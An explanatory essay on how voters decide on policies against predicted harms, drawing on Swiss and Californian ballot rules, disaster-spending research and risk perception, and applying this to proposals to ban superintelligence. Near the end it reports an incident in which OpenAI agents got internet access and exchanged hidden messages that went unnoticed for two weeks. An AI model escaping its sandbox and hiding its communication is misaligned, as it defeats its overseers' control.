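# How voters decide on policies against predicted harms, and what their record suggests for AI rules

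## Policies against predicted harms, and how publics vote on them

An anticipatory policy is justified mainly by a predicted harm that has not yet happened or has barely begun. Examples include a basic income for workers whom machines may one day replace, cuts in carbon emissions, and a ban on a technology that has not yet hurt anybody. Voters in Switzerland, Germany, Austria, Italy, Sweden, Taiwan and the United States have decided on such policies, or similar ones, since the 1970s. The same kind of choice now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where some people want preemptive AI governance, meaning binding limits on AI that a state adopts before the harms they target occur.

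A policy against a predicted harm burdens people now for a later benefit, and nobody can be sure that the harm will come. Scholars have tended to study these features separately. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Alan Jacobs focuses on cost and delay, asking why some elected governments make policy investments, which impose short-term costs on citizens to secure long-term social benefits. Jacobs describes politics as "a struggle over who gets what and a struggle over when", a line Jonathan Boston quotes in a lecture on the politics of time. Policy investment is a broader category than anticipatory policy because it need not involve uncertainty. For example, a government that raises contributions today to pay pensions in thirty years is making a policy investment, even though everyone agrees that people will grow old and need them.

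Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* studies American debates over nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. Most public policy responds to ongoing harms. DeLeo contrasts these with "anticipatory problems", future harms that worry people now because they might be catastrophic.

A recent California proposal responds to a harm people already feel. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare 2025) describes a measure on child safety in companion chatbots that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put forward in December 2025. By March 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they link to ChatGPT. The measure's supporters could therefore point to particular children, while supporters of a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI that would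 outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, have no comparable cases to cite.

Many policies address both a present harm and a predicted one. The planet has already warmed, but most of the argument for carbon cuts concerns the decades ahead. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, use climate as their example of costly action today for benefits that will not arrive for decades. A basic income can be a remedy for poverty now or a hedge against automation later, and the same campaign may argue both. As a rough test, a policy is only partly anticipatory if the case for it would hold even if the forecast turned out wrong. A yes vote on such a policy is weaker evidence that voters will act on a forecast.

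### The ways a public decides

Researchers at the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau, who keep the largest database of popular votes, use "referendum" for any vote on a policy issue that a state or state-like body organizes. Using that definition, *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 national votes in 2025, in nine countries and one territory. Switzerland held five of these and another 97 in its cantons, the country's member states, which is why so much of the evidence on anticipatory policy is Swiss. Narrower terms are also useful, because referendums differ in who writes the question and in what a yes vote commits anyone to do.

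A popular initiative is a proposal that citizens put to a public vote by collecting signatures. In Switzerland, a federal initiative can change only the constitution, not ordinary laws. The official guide *popular initiative*, on ch.ch, sets out the steps. A committee of 7 to 27 voters writes the text and has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. The Federal Chancellery translates the text and, under the rules in its *Eidg. Volksbegehren*, checks that the title does not mislead. Parliament can declare the initiative invalid if it breaches binding international law or bundles unrelated matters. Otherwise it goes to a vote unless the committee withdraws it. The vote may be years away, because the government and parliament deliberate first.

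Parliament can also answer an initiative with a counter-proposal, which is a rival constitutional article on the same ballot or an ordinary law that takes effect if the initiative is withdrawn or rejected. The cantons have similar procedures. Labud and colleagues report that cantonal voters faced twelve initiatives alongside a counter-proposal in 2025, and that the counter-proposal won the larger share in ten cases. A solar energy initiative in Bern got 28.8 percent and parliament's alternative 66.7 percent. A voter who rejects an initiative may therefore want a milder version of it, which can't be seen from the initiative's result alone.

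In Switzerland, a referendum is a vote that citizens force on a law parliament has already passed. They need 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the law's publication, or the backing of eight cantons. Voters can only accept or reject the law as written. In September 2025, just over 50 percent of voters approved a law creating a state-run electronic identity in such a vote. Four years earlier, voters had rejected a version that relied on private companies.

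Americans use "ballot measure" for any question that goes to voters, whoever put it there. There is no federal process, so voters cannot decide a question for the whole country this way. According to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure*, 26 states allow measures that citizens start by petition. Citizens can propose ordinary laws in 21 states and constitutional amendments in 18, and in 23 they can force a vote on a law already passed, which is called a veto referendum. Legislatures also put questions on the ballot, and in every state except Delaware they must do so to amend the state constitution.

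In California, sponsors write the measure, but state officials describe it to voters. The California Elections Code's *Section 9051* (2023) caps the ballot title and summary at 100 words, not counting an estimate of the measure's effect on state and local budgets. Sponsors of a new law for the November 2026 ballot needed 546,651 valid signatures in six months. Few sponsors get that far. Since the process began in 1911, 401 initiatives have reached the ballot and 35 percent of them have passed, according to Klaus and colleagues.

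A measure that passes can be hard to undo. LAist quoted a critic of the chatbot initiative's later form who pointed out that any change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which is awkward when the technology keeps changing. EPIC and its allies objected that OpenAI, which families were suing, would have written the rules that govern it. The advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) noted with relief that OpenAI decided in February 2026 not to go ahead. Both objections apply to anticipatory measures in general. Whoever drafts the text decides which predicted harm it covers, and if the prediction is wrong, a rule that voters have fixed in place is hard to correct.

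An advisory vote has no legal effect, but its political effect can be large. Governments use such votes to find out what voters think, and voters use them to push governments. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2018) observed that politicians treat most referendums as binding even where the law makes them only advisory. Voters may later reject what they supported in an advisory vote. Slovenians backed assisted suicide in one in 2024, and parliament then passed a law. Opponents campaigned against the law and forced a binding vote on it in November 2025, when about 53 percent voted no. Support for "doing something" about a future risk may weaken in the same way when voters are asked about a specific law.

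The opinion poll is at the far end and binds nobody. The pollster writes the question and picks the sample, and respondents answer without having heard a campaign. Some answers may therefore be non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion until someone asked. Some exercises fall between a poll and a vote. In 2025, Hungary's government ran a "consultation" on whether Ukraine should join the European Union and announced that 95 percent were against. The consultation had no legal basis and no independent check on the result, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion.

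In most of these votes, supporters of the precaution need a yes vote to win. Unsure voters tend to vote no and keep things as they are (status quo bias), so the precaution usually starts at a disadvantage before anyone has argued about the forecast.

### When a majority is not enough

Some countries count a referendum result only if it meets a quorum, a minimum number of votes or of yes votes. A turnout quorum requires a set share of the electorate to vote. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) advises against turnout quorums because opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home. It gives the example of an electorate in which 48 percent favor a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent do not intend to vote. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53 percent and the proposal wins overwhelmingly. If they stay at home, turnout is 48 percent, and the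 proposal fails under a 50 percent quorum.

Votes to repeal a law are valid in Italy only if turnout reaches 50 percent, so opponents can defeat a proposal by not voting. In June 2025 the government opposed five proposals on labor law and citizenship and asked citizens not to vote. Each proposal won a majority of the votes cast, and three won more than 85 percent, but all five failed because turnout fell short.

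An approval quorum requires yes votes from a set share of all eligible voters, which protects existing law whether or not that law is cautious. In August 2025 Taiwan voted on reopening the Maanshan nuclear power plant, which had closed three months earlier. About 74 percent voted yes (4,341,432 to 1,511,693), but the proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, roughly 5 million people. Unusually, the precaution was already in place, and a yes result would have undone it.

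Switzerland has no turnout quorum for these votes, but any change to the constitution needs a double majority, meaning a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons. The ch.ch page *Popular majority and majority of the cantons* explains that each canton's vote follows the majority of its voters, and that six former half-cantons, among them Basel-Stadt and Obwalden, have half a vote each. The other twenty cantons have one vote each, for a total of 23, so a proposal needs 12. Rural Uri has the same one vote as Zurich, which has many times its population. A proposal with strong support in the cities can therefore fail even if most voters nationwide approve it.

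A popular initiative against a predicted harm must meet a stricter approval requirement than a law on the same subject that parliament writes and opponents challenge, because an ordinary law needs only a majority of voters. The Council of Europe accepts double majorities in federal states, and approval quorums for questions of fundamental constitutional importance. Its Parliamentary Assembly was more skeptical in 2018 and suggested extending the advice against quorums to supermajorities, but agreed that big changes should have broad support.

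Because of these rules, a proposal can fail with three quarters of voters against it or three quarters in favor. The share of yes votes is usually a better measure of what the public wants than whether the proposal passed. Where there is a turnout quorum, even that share is misleading, because opponents may have stayed home to keep turnout below the quorum.

### When a yes is worth it

Suppose a voter cares only about consequences and wants to know whether to accept a cost now to avoid a harm later. The sum is short. Yes is worth it if

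*p* × *h* × *r* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of the harm if nobody acts, *h* is its size, *r* is the share of the harm the policy would prevent, *d* is the weight the voter puts on the future, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the cost now. The voter has to measure *h* and *c* in the same unit and for the same people, either the household or the whole country.

Suppose a harm of 10,000 has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a policy that costs 100 would prevent half of it. For a voter who gives the future half the weight of the present, the policy's expected benefit is 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250. That is more than the cost, so the voter should vote yes, even though the harm will probably never happen.

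If the voter instead distrusts the government and thinks the policy would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the left side falls to 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. The answer is then no, even though the voter believes the forecast as much as before. These numbers are only illustrative. With the other figures held fixed, the voter should say yes whenever *r* is above 0.2, and when *r* is 0.5 a probability of just over 4 percent is enough. A vote against a policy on a predicted harm is therefore poor evidence that people think the danger is imaginary. They may think that the danger is real but that the policy would not work, that it is too expensive, or that the harm will come after their lifetimes.

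The calculation also depends on whether the vote is binding, because an advisory yes vote that ministers can ignore has a lower *r*. Beside the summary of a measure, California voters see an official estimate of its effect on public budgets, which is part of *c*. They get no official estimate of *p* or *h* and must rely on the campaigns for those.

Many voters don't reason this way. Some follow a party, and some object on principle to a ban, or to the risk itself, regardless of how the calculation turns out. The inequality is still a convenient way to state the disagreement about how publics treat predicted harms.

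One view is that voters reject policies against predicted harms because the burden is certain and immediate, while the benefit is distant and depends on a government they may not trust. A second is that voters will restrict a technology before it does harm, because the possible damage looks enormous and they lose almost nothing by giving up something they do not yet use. A third is that people have no settled opinion about speculative futures and no estimate of *p* or *h*, so their answer depends on the wording, the campaign and whom they trust.

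## The view that voters refuse to pay now for a predicted harm

People who hold this view usually start with the timing of elections. Voters who start paying a new tax this year will remember it at the next election, but the flood it should prevent may be thirty years away, and many of the people in its path are too young to vote or not yet born. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, lay out the argument before testing it, noting that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan scheduled the deepest cuts in their countries' earnings-related pensions to begin more than a decade after the laws passed. Policies against predicted harms have the opposite timing, with the burden first and the benefit last. If voters mostly judge what they have felt since the last election, we should expect governments to adopt such policies rarely, and mainly when something shields them from voters.

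### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The best-known evidence concerns natural disasters, which strike more or less at random. The US government spends money on them both before and after they happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched this federal spending in some 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, mostly payments after the event such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They then compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between, say, a Gulf Coast county and one in Vermont could not explain the result.

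When relief spending in a county went from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically no different from zero, and the two authors could reject the hypothesis that voters reward both kinds of spending equally.

Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness cut later damage by more than $7 within a single four-year election cycle, and by about $15 in total. These are averages, and the next dollar would save somewhat less, since governments probably do the most urgent projects first. Despite these savings, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

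Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations and found little support for some obvious ones. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the reason. They rewarded large projects no more than small ones. Spending in the year before an election counted about as much as spending over the whole three years before it, so these voters were not simply forgetting all but the last few months.

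Relief spending won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it went to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether paying people to prepare, for example with a check for storm shutters, would also win votes.

### Success that nobody sees

Their data could not test one explanation they listed, that voters find the benefits of prevention harder to see than those of relief. A relief check has an amount printed on it, but to appreciate a levee, voters have to imagine the flood their town would have had without it. Prevention makes the news when it fails, but when it works, voters see what they would have seen if there had never been a danger.

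Voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security after September 11, 2001, on which governments may have spent too much. They also looked at Project Impact, a federal program of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favorable to Democrats in those counties than elsewhere. The government had picked the communities, so the gap may have other causes. The new administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle. Project Impact later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

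Public attention to a risk also fades after a disaster. Writing in Good Authority early in the Covid pandemic, Malhotra cited surveys of New Orleans residents after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By 2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the drop but hardly all of it.

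Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, reached a bleaker result with a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational. These voters know that the government spends less on prevention than would be good for them, but they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. The problem arises because voters don't know politicians' motives.

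Most voters can't check whether a town needs a new levee, so they can't tell whether a mayor who proposes one fears a flood or wants to give a friend the contract. Suppose, to simplify, that 20 mayors in 100 are corrupt and 18 of those propose a levee, while 24 of the 80 honest mayors propose one because the river is dangerous. Of the 42 mayors who propose levees, 43 percent are corrupt, compared with 20 percent of all mayors. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs then have a reason to propose fewer levees, which makes the remaining proposals look even more suspicious. Disaster relief raises less suspicion because anyone can see the damage. Suspicion about a levee is also harder to dispel because decades may pass before a flood shows whether it was any good.

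### Impatience, doubt and distrust

Voters may reject a policy against a predicted harm out of impatience, caring less about a benefit because it comes late. They may also doubt that the benefit will come, because forecasts can be wrong and a long chain of cause and effect can fail at any step. Or they may distrust the institutions involved, expecting officials to spend the money on something else or a later government to drop the policy. In the inequality from the previous section, impatience lowers *d*, while doubt and distrust lower *r*. Because all three lead to the same no vote, researchers cannot tell them apart from election returns, but they can try to with survey experiments.

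In February 2008, Jacobs and Matthews had 1,067 American adults read a short brief saying that Social Security, the US public pension, would run short of money at some date, and that taxes would then rise and benefits fall. A smaller tax rise and benefit cut now would avoid this. The researchers set the date at random to 5, 10 or 40 years away. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for acting now was 0.10 higher when the crisis was 5 years off than when it was 40 years off. That is about the same as the gap in support between people with and without a college degree, and Jacobs and Matthews saw no "radical discounting". Average support was only 0.40, so the reform was unpopular at any distance. The true effect of a 40-year delay may be larger, because respondents did not fully believe the date. Those who read "40 years" typically guessed 20 when asked later.

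Jacobs and Matthews report that the delay mattered to respondents who distrusted the government, while those who trusted it cared little whether the benefit came soon or late. They found little sign that people rejected the distant benefit because they expected to die before it arrived. The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), attributes much of the bias toward the present to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it, and finds little evidence of impatience.

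The evidence that doubts about the policy itself matter is weaker than the evidence that distrust of government does. When some respondents also read that experts thought the plan easy to carry out, the gap in support between near and distant benefits shrank. But in the 2008 working paper, this reassurance added only 0.04, on a 0-to-1 scale, to people's belief that the reform would work. The evidence on trust is weak in a different way, because the researchers could only measure trust, not assign it at random, and people who distrust the government differ from others in many ways.

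In later experiments, Jacobs and Matthews varied the institution that would manage the work. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015) describes a proposal to raise the gasoline tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. The roads and the tax were the same in every version, so impatience cannot explain the difference.

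Support also rose when the law reserved the money for its purpose in a separate trust fund, but handing budget decisions to unelected, nonpartisan officials did little to raise it. The full article, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), traces the problem partly to what economists call time inconsistency. Once a government has collected the money, it has reasons to break the promise that helped it collect.

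A Finnish experiment fits this account less well. In February 2019, researchers showed about 830 adults seven pairs of policy proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals' features varied at random so that the researchers could measure how much each one mattered, a design known as a conjoint experiment. Benefits that would arrive in 5 to 10 years were as popular as benefits within 2 years. A wait of 20 to 30 years reduced support for a proposal by only 3.7 percentage points, while a large tax increase reduced it by about 19. A small tax increase did not reduce support when the benefit was near, but reduced it by about seven points when the benefit was decades away.

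So the Finns were fairly patient, and they minded the price much more than the wait. Contrary to the American result, trust made no clear difference to their patience, but only 87 respondents were in the high-trust group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Proposals still lost nearly six points if the European Union would make the decision, and about six if politicians and experts disagreed.

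*Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 4,700 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to cut global warming or public debt. The questions stated that people alive today would bear costs to benefit people in the future. In all four countries, trust in the national parliament or congress predicted support better than concern for future generations did. Accounting for people's confidence that the policies would work shrank the link between trust and support by more than 60 percent. Trust seems to matter largely because it makes people believe the policy will work.

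The same surveys included a small experiment on whether people expect governments to deliver. Some respondents rated how much future people would gain if warming or debt actually fell. Others rated the gain if the government said it was introducing policies to achieve this. Everywhere except China, people expected less from the announcement. The researchers also tested whether ordinary people discount as economists do, expecting people today to sacrifice less when the future looks richer. People who expected living standards to rise were instead more willing to make sacrifices. Most of these results are correlations. People who give a high score on one 0-to-10 question may also do so on the next, which would inflate the link between trust and support but would not affect the comparison in the announcement experiment.

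*Measuring time preferences in large surveys* (Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) measured patience directly and found that patient people were more likely to support a local investment with delayed benefits, but no more likely to support complex long-term policies. Impatience therefore has some effect when the trade-off is simple and local, but it looks like the weakest of the three explanations for large national policies.

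### Voters who say they prefer prevention

More recent work disputes that voters dislike prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed about 2,900 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and still did after reading arguments for putting relief first. Many brought up prevention in their own words before the survey mentioned it, so it is unlikely that they were only giving a socially acceptable answer.

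Gilens and colleagues argue that Healy and Malhotra measured electoral rewards and inferred voters' preferences from them. Voters who want levees may still not reward the president who built them, because they never heard about the work. Politicians may then mistake the missing reward for a lack of interest in prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

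They also checked their surveys against real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, and where such a measure had been polled, the poll closely matched the result. That counts against the idea that voters especially dislike paying for prevention. The record is still less impressive than the 69 percent would suggest, since a policy that popular might be expected to do better than average. Short, a co-author, told Georgia Tech that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties and officials explain the need. Short is more or less assuming that voters trust the people doing the spending.

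Floods, fires and epidemics are also familiar. Americans already know that hurricanes happen, so support for levees shows that voters will pay to reduce a known danger, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay to avoid something that has never happened.

### The default to no

Ballot measures also face status quo bias, which has little to do with the future. This bias need not be irrational, since a no vote leaves the question open for another year, a yes vote may be hard to reverse, and voters at least know what they are keeping. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians complain that initiatives are too complicated and that they lack the information to choose, so many look at who supports and opposes a measure. Opponents therefore only have to make a forecast look disputed, not prove it wrong.

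The state's 35 percent pass rate covers only initiatives that reached the ballot. Sponsors have filed 2,152 proposals since 1911, and about a fifth collected enough signatures to qualify, so roughly one filed proposal in fifteen became law. These figures cover every subject, so they show how hard it is to pass an initiative but not how voters treat predicted harms.

Voters can approve spending against a predicted harm. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money, 67 percent voted in favor. But the state was borrowing the money, so voters did not have to pay up front, and the supporters' ballot argument cited Katrina.

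### Reasonable doubt, and what it means for AI rules

Much of this evidence supports the reply that voters who seem myopic may instead doubt that governments will keep their promises. People who have watched governments divert money and abandon programs are right to discount a benefit promised for 2060. They don't need to trust the government to deliver a relief check that has already arrived, so the pattern that Healy and Malhotra found could come from voters who care about the future but doubt that promised benefits will arrive. The gasoline tax experiment supports this reply best because it changed only the institution.

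The reply has limits. Some people who tell pollsters they are distrustful may simply not want to pay, since distrust is a more respectable reason than indifference. Reasonable doubt can also leave everyone worse off. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters know they are getting too little prevention but cannot reward more of it.

The two readings lead to different expectations about preemptive AI governance. If voters are impatient, their support for limits on AI should depend mostly on how soon the harm is predicted to happen. A forecast of serious harm by 2030 should win many more votes for limits than the same forecast for 2060, and campaigners should focus on arguing that the danger is near.

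If voters doubt that a rule will deliver what it promises, frightening them will do much less to win their support. Support should depend on whether the rule looks enforceable and who is in charge of it. A limit that binds companies in one country but not their rivals abroad would look weak even to people who take the danger seriously. If the experiments on budget rules carry over to AI, an independent expert regulator may reassure voters less than its designers hope. Backing from an AI company could reduce support, since voters can't tell whether the company wants safety or protection from competitors. Critics raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI's chatbot measure in California.

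Under both readings, elected politicians face the same problem after a rule passes. Ten years without a disaster would look like proof that the danger was exaggerated, and the companies could point to everything the rule had cost. A politician who expects this has a reason to wait for the disaster and then lead the response.

How far this applies to AI depends on what voters think they are giving up. Nearly all of the evidence concerns taxes, benefit cuts and public spending, where households can see the cost. A ban on a system that nobody uses yet has no visible cost to households, and if voters see it as free, the main reason to expect them to refuse no longer applies.

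## The view that voters will restrict a technology before it does harm

The opposite expectation is that voters will readily ban a new technology because they fear the danger and think they would lose nothing from a ban. Many campaigners for limits on AI rely on this argument, and they often add the moral claim that it is sensible for the public to act before harm is proven.

### Which dangers people want regulated

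The psychologist Paul Slovic summarized the best-known research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one survey, small groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they seemed. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, well below X-rays and swimming.

The professionals' ranking roughly followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other rankings did not, and ignorance of the numbers doesn't fully explain why, because the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list when asked to estimate annual deaths. But they also thought it could kill an enormous number of people in a disastrous year. In the earlier inequality, this means a very large *h* (the size of the harm), which a count of past deaths cannot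 show.

In a larger study, people rated 81 hazards on many qualities, and most of the ratings could be summarized by two broad ones. "Dread" was high for hazards that seemed uncontrolled, potentially catastrophic, deadly and unfair in how they spread risks and benefits. "Unknown" was high for hazards that seemed new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists. Dread mattered more, and the more of it a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear accidents and DNA technology scored high on both qualities, while bicycles scored low on both.

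Superintelligence seems to fit this profile better than almost anything Slovic studied. Its critics describe a system that nobody has yet seen, that nobody could control, and that might kill everyone.

The research predicts which technologies will alarm the public better than it predicts how a particular person will vote, because the strong correlations are between averages for each hazard. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that qualities such as dread and newness usually explain only about a fifth of the differences in how risky people think something is. The respondents also gave up nothing by saying that they wanted strict regulation.

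Distrust may also affect votes on new technologies differently than votes on taxes. Someone who distrusts the government expects little from a levee program. With a new technology, the promises come largely from companies, and distrust of them is a reason to support a ban. Even a voter who distrusts both may prefer the ban, since officials would have to stop something rather than build something and maintain it for decades.

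### A ban that seems to cost nothing

In the earlier example, a policy that cost a voter 100 was worth it if the chance of the harm was above 4 percent. If the voter thinks a ban would cost only 1, it is worth it at any chance above 0.04 percent. Doubts about whether the policy works also matter less. If the voter expects the ban to prevent only a tenth of the harm, it is still worth it at any chance above 0.2 percent, compared with 20 percent for an equally ineffective policy that costs 100.

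Firms know what they would lose from a ban, because they have investors, staff and half-finished products, while voters lose a benefit they never had. A patient whom a new drug would have cured doesn't know that the drug was possible, so nobody campaigns on that patient's behalf. A related tendency is loss aversion, in which people mind losing something they own more than missing a gain of the same size. In a legislature, a few firms with a great deal at stake can often out-lobby a public with little at stake, but in a popular vote they have to persuade millions of people. In 2005, Swiss voters suspended the growing of genetically modified crops against their government's advice.

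The advantage shrinks as people start using the technology. Status quo bias can also push either way, because a voter may want to keep the law as it is or life as it is. Before a technology arrives, wanting to keep life as it is favors a ban, but afterward both wishes favor voting against one. On this view, campaigners should seek a ban before people start using the technology, largely regardless of when the harm will come.

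### How much proof a ban needs

The precautionary principle is the usual defense of acting early. Its weaker form holds that lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to leave a serious risk unregulated. Governments endorsed a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, limited to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and to "cost-effective measures". Few people object to the weaker form, since nearly every safety rule rests on incomplete evidence, but it permits regulation without specifying how much.

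Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed until people fully understand its potential harms. This rule requires a government to forbid an activity that has not been proven safe, while the weaker rule only allows it to act without proof of danger.

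Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because bans carry risks too. Strict rules on new medicines protect people from badly tested drugs but leave others to die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If a government must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, it may neither allow the technology nor forbid it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks, and loss aversion helps to explain which ones. The prediction that voters will restrict a technology early is plausible because people feel that a ban has no downside, but Sunstein thinks that feeling is mistaken.

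In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a much narrower rule that borrows from John Rawls. People may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad if they cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face something unacceptable under the other options. The feared outcome must also be realistic. The rule is most attractive when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. Sunstein accepts something similar for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators still weigh the downsides of preventing them.

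Much of the AI debate is about whether Gardiner's conditions hold. The condition about probabilities probably does. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as saying that experts are split between those who see a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys civilization and those who put it above 90 percent.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine and in reducing poverty, so the benefits of going ahead are not trivial. He runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and has an obvious interest in the answer. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If a ban in democracies led to that, the cautious option would also have a terrible worst case, and Gardiner's rule would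 no longer clearly favor it. Supporters of a ban can reply that it would only postpone the gains, and that an international agreement would remove the race. The argument depends more on whether such an agreement is achievable than on the philosophy.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The text is short enough for a ballot, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would cover development as well as release, so a company could not build such a system even for its own use. It would not cover existing AI tools. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, and safety research alone could not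 satisfy the requirement for public buy-in.

The statement has no legal force and does not say how to measure scientific consensus or public consent. It also sets no limit short of superintelligence, so a regulator would have to decide how close a company may come. The AI Safety Newsletter described the signers as a bipartisan coalition. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported the institute's own poll, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement.

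Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the usual case against any such ban, which is that an American ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and that it would be unenforceable because superintelligence is an evolving body of knowledge, not a single product. The proposed alternative is to audit high-risk systems and make companies report incidents.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more detailed bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or is capable of working out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then doing so.

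Companies would also have to pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a sign that a model may pose systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because it has no fixed end date, a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving posts unfilled. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds a "corporate death penalty".

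The sponsors cite a recent incident as well as forecasts. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how, in July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Because the incident is a present harm, or at least a warning, support for the bill would be only partial evidence that voters act on predictions.

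The bill's most disputed part is a list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that another trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. If Reason, a libertarian magazine, is right, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies now run, and its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. Whether it covers current systems matters a lot to voters, because it could take away tools they use.

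Some opponents of the bill want strong regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023, objected as soon as the sponsors announced it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but argues that a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also argues that the bill neglects the harms AI does now. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. Companies would still bear the burden of proof, but they could meet it without a new act of Congress.

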